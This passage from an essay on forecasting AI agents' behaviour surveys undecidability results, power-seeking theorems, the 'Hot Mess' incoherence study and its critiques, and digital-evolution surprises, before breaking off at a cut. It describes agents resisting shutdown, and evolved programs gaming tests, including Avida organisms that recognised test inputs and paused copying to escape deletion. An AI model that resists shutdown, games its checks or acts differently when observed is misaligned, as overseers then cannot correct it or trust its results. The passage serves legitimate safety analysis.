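This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will ever print the word "happy". For any program *Q*, we could write a new program that runs *Q* with its printing suppressed and then prints "happy". The new program prints the word only if *Q* finishes. The checker would therefore tell us whether *Q* finishes, for every *Q*, which Turing proved impossible.

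The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but many programs can still be checked individually. For example, it is easy to see what a program does if its only instruction is to print "happy" and stop. Engineers can also write a program in a form that makes checking possible, for instance by limiting how many times each loop repeats. Adding a time limit to the question helps too. To learn whether a program will print "happy" within its first million steps on a given input, a tester can run it for a million steps. This doesn't help if the program is already acting in the world, so the tester needs a safe copy of the program and its surroundings.

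Yampolskiy also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to find out what some complex programs will do is to run them. But Yampolskiy reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld could predict the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible processes while ignoring the small-scale details. Such a process can therefore have unpredictable steps but a predictable overall course.

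*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) studies open-ended search in evolving systems that involve no chance. A fixed rule computes each state from the starting state and the time, and the forecaster knows the rule and the starting state completely. A state counts as adapted if a short program can turn it into a description of the environment. One example is an organism whose genes, read by fixed rules, give the coordinates of food on a grid. The environment can keep changing, so the system may adapt repeatedly, at times δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on.

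Hernández-Orozco and his co-authors define open-ended evolution by growing complexity and, unlike Hughes and colleagues, do not include an observer in the definition. Under the weakest version, a program that lists all the numbers in order could qualify. They therefore define a strong version, in which complexity keeps reaching new highs and never falls by much. Their three measures of complexity all give random strings low scores because they have no structure.

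They prove that if a system keeps adapting and shows strong open-ended evolution by these measures, no algorithm can compute the list of adaptation times. Any algorithm can identify only a finite number of them. To prove this, they suppose that some program could compute the time δᵢ from the number *i*. That program, the system's rule and *i* would then be enough to describe the *i*-th adapted state. The program and the rule have a fixed size, and infinitely many values of *i* look random and so add no structure. For those values, the complexity of the adapted states can grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of *i*, which is extremely slow. Complexity would therefore keep falling back, which strong open-ended evolution doesn't allow.

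This result links one kind of open-endedness to unpredictability, but it applies to few of the cases people worry about. It requires a system with infinitely many possible states, and every real computer has finite memory. Nobody can compute the infinite list of adaptation times, but anyone can still compute the next state by applying the rule. The paper's example of strong open-ended evolution, adapted from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, cannot itself be computed, because running it would require solving Turing's problem of which programs finish. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for other reasonable measures of complexity, though they point to a known algorithm that challenges the conjecture. The theorem does not cover an agent with a broad but fixed goal unless the agent's complexity also grows without end.

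### Predictable means

An agent's means may be easier to predict than its acts or its end result. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment from Arbital about a giant alien machine with an unknown purpose. People who found superconducting cables in it could guess that it moved electrical power efficiently, because power is useful for many purposes. This reasoning applies instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same means.

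In 2012 Bostrom stated the general thesis that some things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue them. Omohundro's chess machine, which resists being switched off and gathers resources in space, is an early illustration. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the planet into computers to do so. Its goal is narrow and abstract, but many other goals also require computers.

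*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of the thesis. It uses Markov decision processes, which consist of a finite set of states, the actions available to the agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy maximizes the agent's reward.

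A small example shows how the theorem works. A robot can switch itself off permanently, or it can enter a corridor that leads to two rooms, A and B, and stay in either one forever. Its goal is to maximize its average reward over the long run, so its time in the corridor doesn't matter. If being off, staying in A and staying in B have different rewards, there are six ways to rank them. Being off comes first in two of these rankings, and in the other four the robot does best by staying on.

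This result follows from symmetry. If the robot should switch off under some reward function, swapping the rewards of Off and A means it should go to A instead, and swapping those of Off and B means it should go to B. Every reward function that favours switching off therefore has two counterparts that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues extend this reasoning to any environment in which the options that follow one action contain a relabelled copy of the options that follow another. In these environments, most reward functions favour the action that keeps more options open. Many environments in which somebody can shut down or destroy the agent have this structure.

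They define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*,

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*\* is the total reward that the best policy earns from *s* onwards, with each reward multiplied by γ for every step of delay. E is the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the Off state has a power of 1/2, because the robot has to accept Off's reward. The corridor has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers. A corridor with nine rooms would have a power of 9/10.

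With 99 rooms and random rewards, a forecaster has 6.6 bits of uncertainty about where the robot will end up, because Off and each of the rooms are equally likely. But the robot has a 99% chance of staying on, so there are only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it will. The forecaster can predict that the robot will keep itself running without knowing its goal, just as the forecaster in the chess game could predict the result without knowing the moves.

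The prediction assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, that the set of states is finite, and that the agent always knows which state it is in. Real systems learn imperfect policies. Most importantly, "most reward functions" counts mathematical possibilities, and designers don't choose reward functions at random. A designer who rewards the robot for being off at night has deliberately chosen one of the exceptions. Turner and colleagues point out that their measure of power depends on which reward functions an agent might have, and that if only Off ever carries a reward, Off has the most power. They make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

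*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results relying on strong assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the general thesis that artificial agents will pursue power by default, though it accepts that the thesis is right about something important. The paper proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options. An agent choosing between a factory and a newspaper, for example, may find the factory better for some goals and the newspaper better for others, so a forecaster who knows only that the agent seeks power can't tell which it will take. According to the paper, the thesis is more predictive when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An option offering that much power would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives.

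Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI causing a catastrophe for humanity by seeking power requires a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems of Turner and colleagues establish it. His objection has force because what is true of a majority of possible reward functions may not hold for the agents that people actually build. A more modest prediction, such as that an agent with a long task will try to keep its access to electricity and to its user's accounts, requires only that the task would fail without them.

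Yampolskiy writes that instrumental goals are universal and that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support. He makes it in the conclusion of a paper about how unpredictable such agents are. The two positions are compatible only because the convergence is in the agents' means, while the unpredictability is in their acts.

### Surprise without competence

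An agent may also be hard to predict because it is inconsistent. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noted that fears about a paperclip maximiser assume an AI that pursues one wrong goal very consistently, a property he called supercoherence. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their behaviour is often a "hot mess" of conflicting and changing aims. He suggested that AI systems might likewise become less coherent as they become more intelligent.

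Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. They gave the same model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 if the mistakes have no consistent direction or are rare.

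The following values use the Brier score, one of the paper's three error measures, for a question whose right answer is A and whose wrong answers are B, C and D.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A in 70% of runs, B in 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| A in 70% of runs, B, C and D in 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| A in 99% of runs, B in 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

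The measurements cover only the model's results, not how it reached them. For the coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed, so two completely different programs that passed every test would count as identical. An agent as competent as Deep Blue could therefore act differently from run to run without increasing its measured error.

The experiments used three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and openly available Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and 500 real software problems, each attempted 30 times. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a simple optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface.

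The clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned longer and on software tasks where they took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with similar accuracy.

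Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy. Among the small networks that imitated an optimiser, increasing size reduced bias faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

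Averaging several answers to the same question can reduce the inconsistency. In tests of o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so an average of ten had about a tenth of the variance of a single answer. Agents that act in the world often can't use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that future failures of capable AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critic who posts as RobertM argues that the paper's measure of incoherence can't support this. A model whose errors are tiny but come mostly from variance would count as highly incoherent, yet it could still be very capable of pursuing goals that people don't want. RobertM also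 thinks the paper's results on model size lean against its conclusion. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models were more coherent on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that a model whose errors came mostly from variance would still be better, because if it pursued a goal nobody trained it to pursue, it wouldn't do so consistently across copies or over time. The last row of the table above is a counterexample. A model that carried out the same harmful plan in one run in a hundred and behaved well in the rest would score 99%, but the harmful runs would all have the same goal. Researchers would have to compare the rare failures themselves to tell whether they resemble one another.

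In a comment on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors conceded part of the criticism. The author described what they measured as "cross-sample error-consistency" and noted that they had not studied whether a model's errors within a single run are related. They also revised the accompanying blog post, and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of the earlier "incoherence".

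Sohl-Dickstein continued to defend the link with task length as extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but questions the explanation. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can make more of them seem plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, but it still gives reason to expect a model's mistakes on a long task to vary between runs, whatever the cause. The evidence comes from models released in 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

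Hägele and colleagues expect the opposite pattern for agents with a poorly chosen objective. They believe that their own tasks had suitable targets. Where a training objective differs from what the designers wanted, they worry that this difference will come to account for most of the error as models grow more capable, because capable models will pursue the given objective more accurately and consistently. An agent that maximises smiles would then depart from its designers' wishes in a steady and fairly predictable direction.

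The method also needs a right answer, since bias is a distance from a target, and an instruction such as "produce art" has none. Hägele and colleagues came closest to testing a task like that when they removed the multiple-choice options from a set of safety questions. They used another model to convert each written answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how widely the answers scattered. The scatter mostly increased with the length of the reasoning. However, it can't be used to distinguish invention from confusion, because thirty good poems on different subjects could scatter as widely as thirty muddled ones.

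## Evolution and search without a fixed goal

Researchers have been building worlds of self-copying programs since at least 1990, leaving a long record of what evolving populations do without a set goal. The record also covers related programs that evolve candidates but score them on a measure the researcher chose.

### How Tierra runs

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes Tierra, a system Thomas Ray built in 1990 that works in a simple loop.

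1. Ray wrote a short program that copies its own instructions into another part of the computer's memory, and he placed it in a memory that all its descendants would share.
2. Each copy receives some processor time, runs its instructions and makes further copies.
3. The copying is deliberately unreliable, so some copies contain changed instructions. These changes are the mutations.
4. Memory is limited, so the system deletes the oldest programs and those that produce the most errors.
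5. Programs that copy themselves quickly and cleanly leave more descendants before deletion, and their instructions spread.

This loop does not score programs for being clever or interesting. The system produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing, though Ray had expected to spend perhaps years adjusting it before anything happened.

The ecology arose from a detail of Tierra's programming language. A program jumps to its copying routine by searching for a short pattern of code, called a template, that matches one of its own. The search can also find a matching template in a neighbour. A mutant that lacked a copying routine could therefore use its neighbour's to copy itself. These parasites spread because they were shorter than their hosts and took less processor time to copy. Programs whose templates no longer matched the parasites' were immune until parasites with new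 templates appeared. Hyperparasites took over a parasite's processor time to copy themselves. Later, some programs relied on identical neighbours to reproduce, and cheats took processor time from these cooperators.

Ray wrote none of these strategies. They meet the standard definition of creativity, at least if value means usefulness to the program itself. Tierra is good evidence that a process with no target or foresight can produce new things its designer did not expect.

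### Why the novelty runs out

Ray's successors hoped that such worlds would keep producing new things for as long as they ran. In 1992, Mark Bedau introduced a set of measurements called activity statistics to test this. They measure whether new adaptive traits, which help their owners survive and reproduce, keep appearing over a long period. Roughly, a trait counts if it stays in the population longer than chance would explain. Alastair Channon's world Geb passed the most demanding version of the test. But Stanley and colleagues found the result unsatisfying, because observers could see creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster and little else of interest. A world can therefore pass the test even when it looks repetitive to a human observer.

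Novelty runs out partly because arms races end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, list three common ways this happens when populations evolve against each other. The populations may settle into a mediocre balance, they may cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, or one may get so far ahead that the other no longer puts useful pressure on it.

Selection can also suppress the changes that novelty depends on. In one project that Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe, researchers let a digital population evolve its own mutation rate, expecting better results, but the rate fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that stopped mutating did better in the short run, although it could no longer adapt. The problem went away when selection favoured short-term gains less strongly. This crudely resembles self-modification, since the population was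 changing how it searched for improvements, and the change made the population's future more predictable.

### Searching for novelty directly

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) describes novelty search, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's method of rewarding novelty itself. The idea came to Stanley while he was breeding pictures on the website Picbreeder.

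The program first reduces each candidate's performance to a behaviour, a short description such as the place where a robot stopped. It scores a behaviour *x* by its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours, which it takes from the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the *i*-th nearest neighbour of *x* and the sum runs over the *k* nearest. If the score exceeds a threshold, the behaviour enters the archive permanently. The candidates with the highest scores become parents, the program mutates their offspring, and the cycle repeats. A behaviour that was novel once earns less as similar ones accumulate around it, so the population keeps having to move.

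Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends. A small neural network steered the robot, using sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal. One version of the program bred the robots that came closest to the goal. The other used novelty search, treating each robot's final position as its behaviour, and gave no reward for approaching the goal.

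A simplified maze shows why this matters. Each robot starts at (0, 0) and the goal is at (0, 10), but a wall just short of the goal makes the direct corridor a dead end. To get around it, a robot must first move sideways. Three earlier robots stopped in the corridor, at (0, 6), (0, 7) and (0, 8). Two new robots then finish their runs, and *k* is 2.

| | Robot in the dead end | Robot that went sideways |
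|---|---|---|
| Where it stopped | (0, 9) | (6, 0) |
| Distance to the goal | 1 | 11.7 |
| Novelty score | 1.5 | 8.9 |

In a maze with a dead end near the goal, a program that rewards closeness to the goal breeds from the robot in the dead end and discards the one that has found the start of the real route. Novelty search keeps the second robot instead. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive because following it leads the search away from the solution. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that the mazes were designed to be deceptive.

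In the actual experiment, novelty search found robots that reached the goal after significantly fewer trials than the version that aimed at the goal. In harder mazes, novelty search succeeded in nearly every attempt, while the other version almost always failed. Other researchers found the same pattern in *BR-NS* (2021), where robots that evolved under a distance-based score got stuck in the dead ends and novelty search reached the goal easily. But novelty search succeeds less often when mazes become very hard. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports 49 successful runs of novelty search in a medium maze and 48 in a hard one, but 39 in a very hard maze and at most 24 in an extremely hard one.

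Novelty search works partly because a maze permits only a limited number of behaviours. A huge number of networks send the robot to the same spot, and the search treats them all as one behaviour. Once robots have stopped in all the easy places, the only new places left take skill to reach, and the goal is among them. A forecaster can't say which network will reach the goal or by what path, but can predict that the stopping points will spread through the maze. In a closed maze, the stopping points will eventually cover the whole space, leaving nothing new to find.

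Novelty search has no target, but the researcher still chooses what counts as a behaviour, and that choice determines what sort of novelty the search will find. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that this makes the method depend on a subjective decision. If Lehman and Stanley had recorded the direction the robot faced at the end instead of its position, a robot could have produced every possible behaviour by turning on the spot at the start.

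### Surprises from narrow objectives

Most of the famous surprises in digital evolution came from programs that had a fixed goal. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 accounts of such surprises from the people involved.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks to move over land. He scored each creature by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which falling turns into speed without walking. Sims had to let the creatures settle before he started measuring.

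GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, was used to fix a program that sorted numbers. It scored each repaired version by the number of tests it passed, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

The robotics researcher Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to cope with broken legs. Their program grouped gaits by how much time each foot spent on the ground and searched for the fastest gait in each group. They assumed that no robot could walk if its feet never touched the ground, but the program found one that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team had not thought of this solution, but it was legitimate, unlike the falling towers and the empty list.

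The fourth case comes from Avida, a descendant of Tierra in which organisms can also run faster by performing logical tasks. Charles Ofria wanted to study organisms whose copying speed stayed constant. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and organisms that recognised these inputs stopped copying during the test. They escaped deletion and copied quickly everywhere else. When he randomised the inputs, organisms appeared that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He stopped this by tracking copying speed along each family line.

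These stories support the premise that an optimiser finds solutions its designers did not think of. Most of the objectives were narrow, such as speed or the number of tests passed, so the stories do not support the idea that a broad goal is responsible. The surprises also did not require great intelligence, since mutation and selection surprised experts in sorting and walking without understanding either. A designer's failure to state exactly what they want may matter more than any gap in intelligence between the designer and the system.

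We can't estimate from the collection how often such surprises happen. Its organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose the ones they liked best. Nobody counted the runs in which a program did what its author expected. Surprises may also be underreported, since researchers often fix an embarrassing result and publish only the final experiment. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to measure how common surprise is. They also report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what will evolve, although new simulations still surprise them.

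At least one of the surprises had a simple statistical explanation. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots that drove towards a light, and expected evolution to produce a well-known design that steers smoothly. Many of the robots approached in spinning loops instead. Smooth steering requires a delicate balance of settings, while a very large range of settings produces useful spinning. Random changes were therefore far more likely to produce spinning, and anyone who had mapped the settings beforehand could have predicted this.

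### Replaying the tape

A result that surprises everyone the first time can still help a forecaster if it happens again. In *Wonderful Life*, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" from the beginning. He thought evolution depends so heavily on accidents that human-level intelligence would probably not appear again. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) observe in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that the evidence is mixed. Unrelated species have often evolved similar adaptations, but neither this nor laboratory evolution has settled how repeatable evolution is.

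Digital evolution makes the experiment possible because a researcher can run a population for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random mutations. If the copies diverge, the cause is chance events after the split. The population's earlier history matters if its copies resemble each other but differ from copies of another population. Ecoffet and colleagues cite Taylor and Hallam (1998) and Wagenaar and Adami (2004) as preliminary work on chance and contingency in digital evolution. They note that this research did not address safety or control and predates recent open-ended algorithms.

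In an Avida study by Richard Lenski and colleagues, chance affected whether and how organisms evolved to perform EQU, the most complex function available, which requires comparing two 32-bit numbers. EQU evolved in about half of the populations. Each successful population found a different solution, using between 17 and 43 instructions. Some paths to EQU included harmful mutations, two of which cut the organism's fitness in half. Before a run, a forecaster could have given EQU about even odds of evolving, but would have been far less certain about what code would perform it.

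History had a stronger effect in Aevol, another digital evolution system. Researchers evolved populations that released a substance useful to their neighbours, then made producing it a greater disadvantage. Most populations soon stopped, but a few continued, and did so consistently when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population. In those populations, the genes for the substance often overlapped with genes essential to survival, so a mutation could rarely stop production without damaging the essential genes too. Someone who knew only about the greater disadvantage would have wrongly predicted that these populations would stop, but could have predicted correctly after examining their genes.

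### Convergence in Core War

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) simulated an evolutionary arms race in which a language model supplied the mutations. They used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short programs called warriors fight in the shared memory of a simulated computer, taking turns to execute instructions. A warrior can overwrite its opponent's code to make it crash, and can also rewrite its own.

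In each round, GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and altered existing ones, and the system looked for one that did best in a battle with all the previous winners. That warrior then joined the opponents for the next round. The scoring rule stayed the same, but the difficulty of the task kept changing. Kumar and colleagues ran this 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior.

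The researchers compared the warriors from different runs by behaviour and by code. To measure behaviour, they recorded how well each warrior scored against each of 317 human-written opponents that it had not met during evolution. To measure code, they used another model to turn each warrior's source code into a list of numbers. Over successive rounds, the warriors from different runs became more alike in behaviour but remained just as varied in code. They also became more general, beating or drawing with a larger share of the human-written opponents.

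Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects, but they stress that it is weak. It shows up only in statistics over many runs, not in every run, and on their fitted curves full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. They also measure behaviour by its results. If most warriors come to beat most opponents, their lists of scores will look alike whatever tactics they use, so some of the convergence may just reflect improvement.

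Kumar and colleagues also fitted a simple linear model to predict a warrior's generality from its code alone. The model explained about 46% of the variation among the warriors it was tested on, a notable result for a game in which a small change to the code can reverse the outcome of a battle. This means a forecaster can partly predict what a self-rewriting program will achieve without running it.

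The researchers did not choose any warrior's tactics, but their choice of opponents also affected the arms race. When each new warrior had to beat only the latest winner, the runs contained many rock-paper-scissors cycles. Testing new warriors against winners from up to ten earlier rounds cut the number of cycles by 77%.

### Senses and the size of the world

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, varied the surroundings more systematically. Its agents live on a grid and have to collect water, energy and a building material called biomass. Each has a small neural network with no memory. Agents receive no reward, but those that gather enough can produce a child, which inherits the parent's network with random changes. The largest populations exceed 60,000 agents.

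One set of experiments took place on a beach between water and dry land. Agents that wandered inland often failed to find their way back and died of thirst, leaving their biomass on the land, so the sea gradually lost the material its population needed to reproduce. Any agent that could walk inland, eat and return would have had plenty of food. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and count it as having evolved when the loose biomass on land falls by at least 10% from its peak.

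They gave some populations a compass and ran each condition four times.

| Width of the world in squares | Mining evolved, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mining evolved, without compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Without a compass, every population in the three smallest worlds died out. Because each condition had only four runs, Bejjani and colleagues added 192 runs in two of the world sizes. Populations in the 128-square worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the 512-square worlds, and mining evolved about six times as readily in the larger worlds.

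The shape of the land also mattered. In 512-square worlds, populations with a compass learned to mine in all four runs on an island and all four on an isthmus, but in only two of four around a lake and three of four beside a channel. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that agents on the island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or west, while no rule that simple works around the lake or channel. If they are right, a person could make a reasonable guess from a map about where mining will evolve.

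Eyesight also made outcomes more consistent. In an ocean world 512 squares wide, four populations that could see had average sizes between 16,200 and 16,560, while four without sight ranged from 5,448 to 10,354. Agents that could see spent more time eating and less time moving, and about three-quarters of their attacks killed another agent.

Aaron Walsman, who led the study, explains in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article for the Kempner Institute, that an early accident is less likely to wipe out a larger population, which also has more time to recover. Averaging over more agents could also make a large world look steadier, so the researchers ran further experiments to check that this was not the whole explanation. Their results count against the idea that a bigger open-ended system is always harder to forecast. But the agents were very simple, and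 the researchers could recognise mining only after they had seen it. A larger world with more complex agents might allow behaviours that nobody has thought to measure.

### Which forecasts work

In these systems, forecasters are best at predicting what a behaviour achieves and worst at predicting the exact code or order of mutations that produces it. For example, in a large beach world whose agents have a compass, a forecaster could reasonably predict that some agents will find a way to bring food back from the land, but nobody could write down the winning network in advance. In the terms used for Deep Blue, a forecaster can sometimes predict the means but not the acts, and there is no end result to predict because nobody has set one.

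To make this kind of forecast, people need to know what the agents can sense and do, which resources are scarce, and what raises an agent's chance of reproducing. Even then, they often miss what later seems obvious. Ray knew that Tierra programs could use each other's code and that shorter programs took less computation to copy. In hindsight that makes parasites likely, but they still surprised him. Repeated trial runs are more reliable than intuition, and the convergence in Core War became visible only because there were 96 runs.

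A system released into the world runs only once. If a useful behaviour evolves in half of all trial runs, operators can't predict from the trials whether it will evolve after release. An invention that evolves only once in thousands of runs may never appear in the trials, even though it may be the most important one.

Operators can try to steer the system as it runs, but their control is indirect. Ecoffet and colleagues compare them to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but can't control how people respond. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, and it produced people whose desires are imperfect proxies for both. Selecting directly for a trait can work well, as when breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. Changing one part of an ecosystem is riskier. The cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest had no effect on it and did great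 ecological damage.

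## Human happiness as an objective

A designer who wants an agent to make people happy has an end result in mind, unlike the builder of a world such as Tierra. The designer must decide what happiness is, choose something measurable to stand for it, and train the agent on that measurement. A mistake at any of these steps changes what the agent does.

### Three different targets

Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a person's life go well. Some hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain count. Others hold that a person's life goes well when they get what they want, whether or not they enjoy it. Still others hold that certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, benefit people even if they neither want nor enjoy them.

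In ordinary life the three usually go together, because most people want friends and enjoy having them. But an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest, and that differs between the three scales. Suppose an agent has a year to help a composer who wants to finish a symphony, and can score each plan out of ten.

| Plan | Pleasure | Satisfied desires | List of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug that keeps her content all year | 10 | 1 | 1 |
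| Money and solitude, so that she finishes the symphony but has a frustrating year | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| A shared house, exercise and teaching, with the symphony half done | 7 | 4 | 9 |

A different option scores highest in each column. Averaging the columns favours the shared house, but if satisfied desires count double, the agent should choose money and solitude. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses happiness as his example of a value that a programmer would have to turn into a utility function, and says that justice, freedom or democracy would raise similar problems.

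### Hibbard's proposal and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought machines could learn to recognise happiness by watching people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted to give machines emotions rather than rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes in them.

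1. Simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Designers hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values. Human happiness then reinforces whatever behaviour led to it, and unhappiness discourages it.
3. The intelligent machines also learn to predict people's future happiness, and the predictions serve as values too.

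Hibbard warned against reducing these values to one number. If three people have happiness levels of 8, 6 and 1, the average is 5. If the unhappiest person dies, the average rises to 7, so a machine that maximised the average could gain from the death. He took a mother's love as his model because a mother values each child and gives the most attention to those who need it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a May 2003 mailing-list message that a euphoria drug would satisfy a machine whose objective was human happiness, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" (quoted in Hibbard, 2003, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). The machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins.

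In a chapter on AI risk that he circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky (2008) used smileys instead of mannequins. He asked whether a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would also count a tiny picture of a smiley as a smile. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* reprints his answer, which was that a superhuman AI with its own nanotechnology might tile the galaxy with these tiny pictures. He compared this to an old story, possibly untrue, about a network the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, the photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days, and the network learned to recognise the weather.

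Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions better than people do, and a smiley would not fool them. He had also changed the design in 2004 so that one set of learning processes would continually update its criteria for who is human and who is happy, rewarded when people agreed, while another set learned how to act. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, added that the objection contradicts itself, since it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a face.

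Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that the AI is its code, so it doesn't receive that code and check it against the programmer's intentions. A young AI can't make trillions of smileys, so its trainers never get the chance to mark them as wrong. Once it can, the smileys far outweigh the trainers' frowns. He saw no relevant difference between Hibbard's old and new designs.

Yudkowsky was right about the supposed contradiction. In Hibbard's design the reward comes from the recogniser, so the rest of the machine could know that a smiley isn't a person and still have reason to make smileys if the recogniser counted them. Hibbard's better point is that designers could hard-wire a recogniser good enough to reject smileys. Most people would now expect an ordinary image model to do that. But a recogniser that makes one mistake in a million ordinary photographs may make mistakes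 far more often on objects that nobody has photographed, and a powerful maximiser has reason to search among those objects.

Yudkowsky dismissed the 2004 design too quickly, because people who keep correcting the recogniser may catch a mistake while the machine is still weak. The design has a different weakness. It makes people's agreement part of the reward, so the machine gains by influencing what they agree to.

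Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard conceded that his idea would fail. In his later versions, the machine was meant to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". He now thought that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, which is a different problem from the smileys. It could, for example, alter the composer until she wanted nothing more than a glass of water. Better recognition wouldn't prevent this, since she really would be satisfied.

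### Perverse instantiation

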